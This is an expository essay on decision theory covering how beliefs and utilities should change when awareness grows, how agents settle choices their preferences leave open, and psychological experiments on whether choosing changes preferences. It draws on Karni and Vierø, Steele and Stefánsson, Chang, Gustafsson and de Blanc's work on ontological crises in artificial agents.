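When Enrico Fermi created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, people gained a new act, a way of producing outcomes they already knew about, such as electricity and explosions. Columbus encountered a new outcome. While looking for a sea route to India, he could allow for drowning, turning back or arriving, but not for finding an unknown continent. Both examples come from *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010). Their theory appeared in a journal in 2013 and has become the usual starting point for work on awareness growth.

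Someone can also realise that an outcome she had already considered divides into more specific ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson imagine a filmgoer who expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language might be easy or hard to follow, which matters because she speaks both languages badly. Each possibility she had considered now splits in two. They call this refinement, and contrast it with expansion, as when she realises that the film could be a drama.

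Karni and Vierø distinguish new acts from new outcomes precisely by constructing states from acts and outcomes. A state specifies which outcome each act would have. If the tenant can rent flat A or flat B, and each may turn out quiet or noisy, there are 2² = 4 states. A third flat would make 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into one where the new flat is quiet and one where it is noisy. If she instead realises that either landlord might sell, each of the two flats has three possible outcomes, so there are 3² = 9 states. Four of these are the old states, and in the other five at least one landlord sells.

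Some discoveries link an action and an outcome that the agent already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors did not know that the bowls could help spread the disease. In Karni and Vierø's theory, an agent who learns of such a link assigns positive probability to states that it could already describe but had considered impossible.

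### Reverse Bayesianism

When awareness grows, Karni and Vierø require the old states to keep their relative probabilities. If π₀ gives her probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards, then for any two old states *s* and *s*′ that she considered possible,

π₁(*s*) / π₁(*s*′) = π₀(*s*) / π₀(*s*′)

They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because the old probabilities shrink in proportion when new states enter, whereas in Bayesian updating the remaining probabilities grow in proportion when states drop out. If a new act has split the old states, the rule applies to the total probability of each old state's pieces.

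Suppose the tenant realises that the landlord of flat A might sell, and puts the chance at 20 per cent. She is sure that the landlord of flat B won't sell, so three of the five new states have a probability of zero, and the table omits them.

| Flat A | Flat B | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| quiet | noisy | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| noisy | quiet | 0.20 | 0.16 |
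| noisy | noisy | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| sold | quiet | not considered | 0.12 |
| sold | noisy | not considered | 0.08 |

The probabilities of the first four states are still in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. If a quiet flat has a utility of 10 and a noisy one 4, flat A originally had an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and flat B had 7.6, so she preferred A. Flat B's expected utility is still 7.6, but flat A's is now 6.56 + 0.2*v*, where *v* is the utility of having to move out after a sale. She should still prefer A if *v* is above 5.2, perhaps because the buyer would compensate her generously, and switch to B if it is lower. If she had put the chance of a sale at 10 per cent, she should still prefer A as long as *v* was above 2.2.

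The utilities of 10 and 4 carry over because Karni and Vierø assume that discoveries don't change how an agent ranks lotteries whose prizes are all old outcomes. The ratio rule follows from the further assumption that an agent's preference between two acts doesn't change if the acts have the same outcome as each other in every new state.

Neither assumption determines *v*, the chance of a sale or how that chance divides among the new states. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. In both theories, a theorist infers the missing numbers from the agent's preferences. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the tenant choose, because Karni and Vierø assume that she has complete preferences over all acts, old and new, as soon as her awareness grows. Those are the preferences she is trying to form.

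The theory helps her more with a third flat, because she has already valued its possible outcomes and only needs to estimate how likely it is to be quiet. If the chance is 90 per cent, its expected utility is 9.4 and she prefers it to both the others. She can derive this preference from her old utilities and some evidence, whereas for a new outcome she would also need a new utility.

A different difficulty arises when an agent starts to describe an outcome more finely, because its old utility does not determine the utilities of its more specific versions. In Karni and Vierø's framework, outcomes are fully specific from the start, so this never happens. Suppose the tenant, who gave a quiet flat a utility of 10, now notices that quiet flats can be bright or dark, and thinks that two thirds of them are bright. Utilities of 12 for bright and 6 for dark would average 10, but so would 11 and 8.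 Like the agent who had never ranked smokiness in a cake, she has to decide how much a new property matters.

### When a new idea changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's setting, where the new states exclude the old ones. But they deny that rationality always requires it, because a new possibility can be evidence about old ones.

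In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, and he then sees her enter his best friend's house. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the two are having an affair, 20 per cent that they are warm friends and 20 per cent that they are mere acquaintances. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not crossed his mind. If he gives this a 50 per cent chance, and thinks that only warm friends would do it, the chance of an affair falls to 30 per cent and the chance of warm friendship rises to 60. It is not irrational for his odds of an affair against warm friendship to change in this way from 3 : 1 to 1 : 2.

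Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She then considers how difficult the dialogue might be, and reasons that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably picked a film with easy dialogue. If she gives easy dialogue an 80 per cent chance, and thinks that 70 per cent of films with easy dialogue and 30 per cent of those with hard dialogue are thrillers, the chance of a thriller rises to 62 per cent. If she prefers comedies, she may now prefer to stay at home, although she likes each kind of film as much as before.

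Steele and Stefánsson reject two defences of the rule. The first is that the filmgoer reasoned badly, since she already knew what the owner was like. They answer that she couldn't have drawn the conclusion without the idea of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the genre. The second defence splits the change into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of more while keeping her old odds, and then learns something in the ordinary way. They reject this because nothing happens between the two steps that she could learn from.

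A weaker rule would have the agent keep the same odds only on the assumption that things are as she used to think. The man's probabilities satisfy this rule, since his odds are still 3:1 if nobody is planning a party. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that even this rule holds in general, because awareness growth can change how a person understands her old beliefs, and she may then be unable to separate them clearly from the new ones.

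Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) revise the theory so that discovering a new outcome can also show that some old states are impossible. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by separating the question of how the agent's set of possibilities changes from the question of how she should then extend her beliefs to it. Roussos argues that theorists can use a rule such as reverse Bayesianism to answer only the second question, and that they need an account of the first before they can state the rule properly.

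### What people do when a new prize appears

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) tested the ratio rule on 344 people. An urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. Participants, who did not know these numbers, watched 20 draws, estimated the chance of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed that it held a new prize, and poured its 15 balls into the first. The new prize was 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. The true chances of the two old prizes fell from 40 and 60 per cent to 32 and 48, but their ratio stayed the same.

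Participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes and, on average, kept the ratio between them almost constant. In one of the four versions of the experiment, a statistical test detected a departure from the rule, but the average change was tiny. More participants shifted the ratio slightly, in one direction or the other, than kept it exactly constant.

Before the second urn appeared, participants on average assigned a probability of about zero to prizes they had not seen, even when the experimenters had warned them that balls with different prizes might be added. The warned participants did ask for higher prices, and Becker and colleagues suggest that they were hopeful rather than fearful about the unknown. In a second experiment, participants sampled coloured marbles from a digital urn without knowing which colours were possible. About a third of them still expected an unseen colour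 after the last draw.

These experiments test how people revise their probabilities when they discover a new outcome, but not how they work out how much they like it. Participants had never seen a 375-token prize in the urn, but they already knew that they would prefer it to 190 tokens. The new prize also gave no information about the old ones, so the experiments didn't include a case like the surprise party.

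*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), the journal version of the study, reports that participants followed the rule when the new situation contained parts of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old view of the chances. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) had already proposed a rule that allows for this. An agent updates in the Bayesian way unless she learns something whose probability was below some threshold. She then adopts whichever set of probabilities now seems most likely to be right.

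An agent may also never get the evidence that would make her reconsider. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, compare two stories about mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. In the first, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, so people breed cobras to collect it. Some of the snakes escape, and the governor sees cobra numbers rise, which he cannot explain given his beliefs. In the second, an imaginary tribe prays before every dawn because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise fits their belief. Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state, meaning that the agent's best action, given her beliefs, produces only evidence she can explain with those beliefs. The tribe will go on preferring prayer to sleep, since its members could discover their mistake only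 by skipping a prayer.

### Making room for an outcome one cannot name

The governor did not foresee the breeders, but a person can suspect that her list of outcomes is incomplete without knowing what is missing. A theorist can represent this suspicion by adding a catch-all, an outcome or event that means "something I haven't thought of". *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains that the theorist can then treat the discovery of a new possibility as splitting it off from the catch-all.

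In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) use a catch-all to analyse the life-changing choices that Paul thought people could not make rationally by imagining the outcomes. In their view, such a choice is unusual because the chooser doesn't know what the possible experiences are. If she knew what they were but not which one she would have, she would face an ordinary risk. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well, which would be an expansion. Or she might find that her enjoyment of other people's company depends on how sociable her child is, which would be a refinement.

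They add a column headed "??" to the chooser's table of possibilities. The numbers here are invented.

| | Easy baby | Difficult baby | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value of becoming a parent | 9 | 5 | *x* |
| Value of staying childless | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the woman ignored the last column, parenthood would score 7.5 on average and she would prefer it. With the catch-all, parenthood scores 6 + 0.2*x* and staying childless scores 7, so she should prefer parenthood only if *x* is above 5. If she would choose parenthood given either kind of baby but still prefers overall to stay childless, an observer can infer that she values the catch-all at less than 5. Steele and Stefánsson recognise that this doesn't give her a way to arrive at *x*.

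For this they propose a principle they call Awareness Reflection. If *v* is her present value function and *v*⁺ is one she might have after her awareness grows, then for any option *f* and event *E*,

*v*(*f*(*E*) | *v*⁺) = *v*⁺(*f*(*E*))

Roughly, on the assumption that a better-informed version of herself would value an outcome at 10, she should value it at 10 now. If she isn't sure what her more aware self would think, she can take an average:

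*v*(*f*(*E*)) = *P*(*v*₁⁺) *v*₁⁺(*f*(*E*)) + … + *P*(*v*ₙ⁺) *v*ₙ⁺(*f*(*E*))

This average is correct only if she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change. She must also expect the probabilities of the events to stay the same, and not care for its own sake which values she ends up with. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she would value the catch-all at 10 and a 75 per cent chance that she would value it at 2, *x* is 4, parenthood scores 6.8 and she prefers to stay childless. If the two values are equally likely, *x* is 6, parenthood scores 7.2 and she prefers to become a parent.

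Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she can estimate these chances from people who resemble her but have already had the experience, and from similar decisions in her own past. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, writing about interventions in the environment, concluded from such experience that unexpected consequences are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson can vary with the type of decision. For example, a person may have found that surprises after changing careers were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This is close to judging an option by similar past cases, except that she compares how good or bad the surprises were and doesn't need to know what the next one will be.

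Karni and Vierø have also suggested that the value of the catch-all could express the agent's general attitude to the unknown. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as a last resort, because the agent would then value the catch-all by how they feel about being surprised rather than by what it might contain.

Their own principle may also seldom apply, as they concede, because the agent must have some idea of what her future values might be. Those values must also be on the same scale as her present ones, a condition that was a problem for Pettigrew's weighted sum too. And if parenthood would change her fundamental values, she should defer only to future selves she regards as more enlightened. She then has to judge which changes would enlighten her and which would merely make her different, and her present preferences may not determine the answer.

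### Moving utilities into a new model

A catch-all lets the agent add to her old description of the world, but sometimes she has to replace that description. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an artificial agent designed to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what its environment contains.

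Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs or a reward signal, which remain defined when the agent changes its model of the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers want certain changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for them.

De Blanc matches the states of the old model with those of the new one and uses the match to assign utilities to the new states. A function φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, based on how closely it corresponds to each. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second function, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, translates old states into new ones.

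A good pair of functions lets the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect similar sensory inputs. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and looks for the pair of functions with the smallest total. The match depends only on how the two models behave, not on what their states are called.

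To test the method, de Blanc used an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions that it could not improve by small changes. The best one matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other square got 0.

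The last column shows the result of the same match if the old utilities were more varied (0, 2, 6 and 10, from left to right).

| New square | Matching old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | about 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. The method also relies only on structure, so if two rooms look alike and respond in the same way to everything the agent does, swapping them doesn't change the total mismatch. An agent that valued only one of the rooms could therefore end up valuing the other.

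The method is also unsuited to really new outcomes. Because each new utility is an average of old ones, it cannot be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. If the fifth square contained something better than anything the agent had known, the agent would still value it at no more than 10. Karni and Vierø's theory allows a new outcome to have any utility, but gives the agent no way to calculate it.

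In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler starting point for an artificial agent that learns from rewards. When the agent reaches a state missing from its model, it gives that state the average value of all the states it knows, regardless of the new state's features. If the known states are worth 2, 4 and 9, the new one starts at 5. The agent then corrects this estimate through experience. Zhu and colleagues prove that, over many attempts, the agent's total loss compared with the best possible behaviour grows at a rate comparable to that of leading methods for problems with no unknown states.

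The proof assumes that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one (the "homeland condition"). The agent's learning method needs initial estimates that are too high, so that it keeps trying a state until experience shows it to be worse. Under the homeland condition, the average value of the known states is a high enough initial estimate. The result also concerns an agent that repeatedly returns to the same starting point, whereas a tenant whose landlord sells the building can't go back and sign the other lease.

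## Settling a choice that no existing preference decides

An agent can compare the properties of two options, recall similar cases, imagine both outcomes and reason from her other preferences, and still prefer neither. She usually has to act anyway. The student torn between law and philosophy may have to answer two universities by the end of the month, and she loses both places if she answers neither.

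### Picking

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann‐Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which people do for reasons, from picking, which they do when they are indifferent between the options but want one of them. A shopper who faces a row of identical soup cans picks one. People pick constantly, and shopping would be hard if they needed a reason to take one can rather than another.

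Picking gets the shopper a can of soup but doesn't give her a new preference, since she would still swap it for the one beside it if someone offered her a penny. The student could likewise choose a career by tossing a coin, but she still wouldn't prefer that career. Unlike the shopper, she isn't indifferent between her options, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle her choice.

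### Boat or train

It is hard to explain how someone could reason their way to picking one option when no preference favours it over the other. Dietrich and Staras adapt an example from Broome in which a traveller intends to visit Venice and believes that she can get there only by boat or train, and that both are equally good. If these three attitudes are enough for her to form an intention to take the boat, they are also enough for her to form one to take the train. The reasoning rules described earlier only add attitudes, so a traveller who applied all of them would end up intending to take both.

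The traveller may reason only as far as a broad intention to take either a boat or a train, which something other than reasoning then narrows. For example, a man who goes into a shop for a bottle of wine may take the one on the left because he is left-handed or saw it first. This often happens, but Dietrich and Staras think people also reason straight to a specific intention. If the traveller narrowed her broad intention by more reasoning, she would again have to choose between two equally good options.

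Another possibility is that her first conclusion keeps her from reaching the second. Her reasoning leads her to intend to take the boat. When she next thinks about the journey, she remembers this intention and stops reasoning. Dietrich and Staras consider this possibility the closest to Broome's own view.

They also consider explanations in which she relies on not yet having decided. The lack of an intention could be a premise, though Broome's account doesn't allow this. Or she could notice she has no intention yet and use that belief as a premise. The belief becomes false once she has settled on the boat, and if she then loses it, she can't go on to reason her way to choosing the train.

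All four explanations have the same result, which Dietrich and Staras describe with a new kind of rule. It has a set of premises, *P*, and a set of rival conclusions, *K*. If *C* is the set of attitudes she has now, the rule changes it as follows:

*C* becomes *C* ∪ {*k*}, for any one *k* in *K*, if *P* ⊆ *C* and *K* ∩ *C* = ∅

Under the last condition, she doesn't yet have any of the rival conclusions, so she can add one but not two. Her earlier attitudes don't entail the one she adds, because she could have reached a rival conclusion from the same premises. Dietrich and Staras infer that logic alone cannot model this kind of reasoning, even for an ideal reasoner.

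The rule gives the traveller an intention but not a preference, so she can board the boat while still thinking the train is just as good. The tie could also come from her being unable to compare the two, in which case she would still have a preference gap when she reached Venice.

### Options on a par

Ruth Chang, who devised the student's case, thinks it would be irrational to settle such a choice by tossing a coin. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that the two careers are "on a par" rather than equally good or incomparable. She regards being on a par as a fourth way for options to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good.

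Chang's simplest example is a diner who finds neither a lemon sorbet nor an apple pie tastier than the other, and still doesn't when whipped cream improves the pie. Chang concludes, as with the lawyer's raise, that the two aren't equally good. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her right now. Chang also thinks the desserts are comparable, since a generous slice of pie might well be better than a thimbleful of sorbet.

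Chang distinguishes the possibilities by asking two questions about the difference in value between the options.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is it greater than zero? | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
| one is better | yes | yes | choose the better one |
| equally good | no | no | pick either |
| on a par | no | yes | commit to one, or drift |

If options are incomparable, it makes no sense to ask how they differ in value. A person can then only "plump" for one, which Chang describes as an arbitrary act outside the scope of reason.

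Chang argues that two things can differ in value without either being better, because values differ in quality as well as amount. This would be impossible for lengths or weights. A teacher may give a B both to an original but poorly developed essay and to a solid one that repeats what she said in class. The essays are in the same neighbourhood of value overall, but they are good in very different ways. Chang considers these two features together sufficient for parity, though she admits that neither is precise.

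Many philosophers think such cases are merely vague, so that it is indeterminate which career is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang answers that we can settle whether he is bald by deciding how to use the word, but the student cannot settle how the careers compare by declaring law the better one. Defenders of vagueness suggest that the question still seems open to her only because she is uneasy about an important decision. Chang denies that it depends on feelings, and gives the example of a teacher comparing two children's finger paintings, where almost nothing is at stake.

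Parity is a relation between the options, whereas a preference gap is a feature of the agent. If law and philosophy really are on a par, the student's preference gap accurately reflects that, and learning more about the careers won't close it.

### Creating a reason by committing

Yet people in this position sometimes reach a definite view. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang starts from the idea that a person can be practically certain that neither option is better, reasonably go on deliberating, and conclude that one is better after all, without having been wrong before. Something must have changed, and Chang thinks it is the person's reasons.

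In her theory, which she calls hybrid voluntarism, reasons come from two sources. Given reasons hold whatever a person wills, as the pain of a burn is a reason to avoid it. Will-based reasons exist because the person has put their will behind something. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, the student can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement then counts in favour of philosophy both as a given reason and as a will-based one, and she may now have most reason to become a philosopher. Another student with the same given reasons could commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer.

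Unlike a promise, such a commitment doesn't need anyone else to accept it. It also doesn't bind her, since she can withdraw it a moment later if she no longer stands behind it. She doesn't have to make it consciously, either. In *Grounding practical normativity*, Chang imagines Jane, who thinks of herself as a free spirit and believes she should be a painter, but has put her will behind financial security.

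The student may also drift into law because it is safe or because it would please her parents, without committing to any feature of the career. Chang considers this rational too, because it doesn't go against her given reasons. But only commitment gives her a new reason, and Chang thinks it also helps make her the particular person she is.

### Can anyone make a reason at will?

One objection is that if willing creates reasons, people could justify anything. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised it against Christine Korsgaard, who traces all practical reasons to the will. On her view, he argued, a Mafioso could give himself decisive reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps. Kantians such as Korsgaard try to prevent this by requiring a rational will to be consistent, but Chang thinks that requirement is too weak to rule out the Mafioso's reason.

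Chang replies that given reasons come first. Suppose a woman receives a bonus and can either donate it to Oxfam or buy a faster laptop. If the given reasons favour Oxfam, committing to the extra speed narrows the difference, but she should still donate. Her commitment can make the laptop the better choice only if the given reasons leave the two on a par. The Mafioso's given reasons are firmly against shooting, so committing to it cannot make it the better choice. Chang accepts that the commitment gives him slightly more reason to shoot, but thinks this is harmless because it can never be enough to justify shooting.

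One could also ask what reason the student has to commit to excitement rather than security. Any such reason, it seems, should already have counted, and without one the commitment looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang answers that there can be given reasons for the student to commit to something, such as wanting to direct her own life, but that no reasons guide her in committing to one thing over another. Chang compares asking for such guiding reasons to asking what reason a startled person has to flinch instead of laughing.

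This reply stops the regress by conceding that nothing the student already values determines which commitment she makes, although given reasons limit what she can commit to. If she comes to prefer philosophy because of a commitment, she has therefore invented the preference.

Even within the limits, it is odd that she could make philosophy the right choice just by willing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a similar problem about intentions, which is that deciding to do something doesn't seem enough to make it what one ought to do. And if she can withdraw a commitment whenever she likes, it is hard to see how she could ever act against the reason it gives her. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons seems mysterious, and argues that social practices, moral principles, interests and values can't adequately explain it. In *What is it to be a Rational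 Agent?*, Chang (2021) appeals instead to metaphysical grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another.

Kay (2025), in *The normative insignificance of the will*, rejects the idea that a commitment directly adds a reason. Kay discusses a committed gardener, whose commitment surely makes some practical difference. She has bought tools, learned about soil and planted seedlings that will die if she neglects them, and these ordinary reasons to carry on could explain much of that difference without any special power of the will. A critic of Chang can therefore agree that commitments matter but deny that the student has a new reason for philosophy on the evening she commits to it, before she has done anything else.

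### Acting for a value one is still acquiring

Chang's student already understands what is good about both careers. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who pursue something whose value they can't yet fully appreciate. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation course because she wants to come to love the music for its own sake, not just to get an easy grade. If she already loved symphonies, she would hardly need the course.

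Callard says that such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one she recognises as an incomplete version of a reason she hopes to have later. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a concert. She already wants the chocolate, but she uses it to help herself learn to hear what others hear in the music. If she got the chocolate without the concert, she would feel she had missed what she came for.

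Callard argues that people can value something partially. A beginner who enjoys one melody and suspects there is more to hear has a weak grasp of music's value, and it gets stronger as she listens. This answers the objection that she either values music already, and has nothing to acquire, or doesn't value it, and can't act for its sake.

This makes aspiration different from an act of will. The music student tries to learn what is good about a symphony rather than deciding it, and she can fail or find out that she was wrong about what it had to offer. Callard also thinks that philosophers make choices like parenthood look more mysterious than they are by treating them as a leap at a single moment. People often grow into new values over years, and the moment of decision is only one part of this.

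Her account explains how a person can work towards a preference they don't yet have. It helps less with deciding which preference to work towards. The student torn between careers could spend a year learning to love either legal argument or metaphysics. If both attempts would succeed, her later enthusiasm for law wouldn't show that she had been right to choose it over metaphysics.

### Moving from A+ to B to A

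Someone who may settle each gap however she likes can lose something by settling several. Chang gives the example of a person who can take an investment banking job with a yearly bonus (*A*⁺), the same job without the bonus (*A*), or a job in interior design (*B*). She prefers *A*⁺ to *A*, and has a gap between *B* and each banking job.

Suppose she gives up *A*⁺ for *B*, and then gives up *B* for *A*. Neither move goes against her preferences, but she is back in her old job without the bonus. If she kept moving to *B* and then back to a banking job that paid £1,000 less than the last one, ten rounds would cost her £10,000 a year, provided she still had no preference between *B* and the banking job after each cut.

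Chang calls such a loss "normative leakage" and thinks it can be perfectly rational. She imagines a world in which one option is always at least as good as the other and everyone can see which. People there would never lose anything in this way, but they also couldn't determine the direction of their own lives, because they would only discover what they ought to do. In our world, people change course and sometimes lose something as a result, and Chang thinks they need not regret it.

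Broome disagrees. He thinks it is vague which career is better, and that there are several acceptable ways to make "better" precise. Some rank design above both banking jobs, and others rank it below both or between them, but none ranks it both above banking with the bonus and below banking without it. So a person who makes both moves must have made a mistake somewhere, and Broome suggests we may mainly blame the first move.

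A life that changes direction over ten years fits Chang's description well. Someone who knows both offers in advance and accepts them within five minutes is harder to defend. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational. He concludes that her mistake is the first trade, because it can lead to something worse than what she has and can't lead to anything she prefers.

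That advice protects her from this pair of offers, but Gustafsson constructs another series in which following it costs her money. The agent starts with an apple, and a few pence don't affect her preference gap between apples and oranges. She knows that someone will make her up to four offers and stop as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | she keeps the apple and pays 1p | she gets offer 2 |
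| 2 | she keeps the apple and pays 2p | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | she swaps the apple for an orange | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | she swaps the apple for an orange and pays 1p | she keeps the apple |

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse. At the third offer, accepting would get her a free orange. Refusing could leave her with an orange and 1p less, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to a free orange, so she would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between an apple for 2p and a free orange, and she might choose either. At the first offer, accepting would get her the apple for 1p. Refusing could leave her paying 2p for it, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the apple for 1p. So she pays the penny, although she could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all four offers.

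Gustafsson uses this series to argue that rational preferences must be complete. It is enough for a person to have some procedure that would rank any two options whenever she compared them. She doesn't need to have ranked every pair in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without having all the sums in memory.

### Refusing anything worse than what one turned down

An agent can also avoid these losses while keeping the gaps in her preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never later choose anything she likes less than that option. The banker who gave up *A*⁺ for *B* would then turn down *A*, which she likes less than *A*⁺, and stay in design.

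The policy also protects the agent against the four offers. If she reaches the last offer, she has already turned down a free orange, so she won't pay 1p for an orange, and she keeps the apple. If she reaches the second, she has turned down the apple for 1p and won't pay 2p. Refusing the first offer will therefore get her a free apple or a free orange. The free apple is better than the apple for 1p and the free orange isn't worse, so she has no reason to pay.

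The essay argues that an agent who knows her future offers can always follow this policy without going against a preference. Suppose the policy ruled out *A* because she had turned down *A*⁺, and she liked her only other option even less than *A*. Then all her remaining options would be worse than *A*⁺. But she would have foreseen this and kept *A*⁺.

The argument fails if something happens that she didn't expect. Suppose the design studio closes without warning, and she can either return to banking without the bonus or be unemployed. She likes both less than the job she gave up, so the policy rules out both, though she clearly prefers one to the other. She would need an exception for options nobody could have foreseen.

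Even without surprises, the policy makes her choice depend on her past. Two designers with identical preferences might both be offered the banking job without the bonus. If one of them once turned down the banking job with the bonus, she must refuse, while the other, who never had that chance, may accept. Gustafsson regards an option that is no longer available as a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect what a person does now. His argument against gaps depends on this assumption, so someone who thinks it reasonable to consider their own history can reject the argument and keep the policy.

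The first designer's policy gives her a reason to turn down banking without the bonus every time, but it doesn't make her prefer design to that job. An onlooker might infer such a preference from her refusals, yet she might have accepted the job if she had never heard of the better banking offer.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists have long suspected that real choices change preferences, whereas picking, as philosophers describe it, leaves them as they were. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household items such as toasters and coffee makers, and then let each choose one of two items to take home. When they rated everything again, they tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening difference the "spread". It was larger when the two items had started with similar ratings. Women who received an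 item without choosing it didn't come to like it more.

Brehm explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. After a close choice, the good points of the rejected item and the bad points of the chosen one are uncomfortable to think about, and people reduce the discomfort by changing their opinions. Many later experiments found the same pattern.

In *How choice affects and reflects preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences ever changed. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a coffee maker a little carelessly, giving each 5 points when she values one at 6 and the other at 4. She chooses the one she values at 6. When she rates them again more carefully, the chosen item goes up by a point and the rejected one goes down by a point. This produces a spread of 2 points even though her preferences haven't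 changed, because her choice reflected a difference that her first ratings missed.

Researchers can correct for this by asking some participants to rate everything twice before they choose. If this group shows a spread, choosing can't have caused it. If that spread is 2 points, and people who choose after the first rating but before the second show a spread of 2.5, choosing accounts for the extra half point. Chen and Risen found a spread among people who chose only at the end, so at least part of the classic effect was a statistical artefact.

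Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) tried another solution in *Do decisions shape preference?*, where they made sure that the choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. Participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs of meaningless symbols, which they were told were destination names shown too briefly to read. Afterwards they were told which destination they had "chosen", and they rated it higher than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change in this way. Sharot and others later reported that the effect was still detectable more than two years after the choice.

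*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the artefact, with about 2,200 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to medium. If two groups differed by this much and their spreads followed bell curves, then about 61 per cent of the time a random person who chose between the two ratings would show a larger spread than a random person who chose after both.

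Choosing probably changes how much people like things, though by less than the early experiments suggested. This doesn't show that choosing closes preference gaps, because similar ratings can mean either that a person finds two items equally good or that she can't compare them. Researchers could test for a gap by slightly improving one item before the choice, then repeat the test afterwards to see whether the gap has closed. They would also have to check when the change happens, since opinions can begin to shift before a person has decided.

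The blind choices also bear on Chang's theory. They suggest that people come to like an option more because they believe they chose it, even when they had no reason to choose it. This is roughly what one would expect if committing to something could create a preference. But if a participant rates Greece higher because she once pressed a button, that doesn't give her a better reason to go there, since she would have come to like Thailand more if she had pressed the other button.

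## Experiments on whether new preferences are found or made

A participant who rates Greece more highly because she thinks she chose it has gained a new preference. The origin of most new preferences is less clear. When someone hears an unpleasant new sound and says she would want 40 cents to hear it again, she may be reporting how much she dislikes it, or she may have made up the figure and could as easily have said 70 cents.

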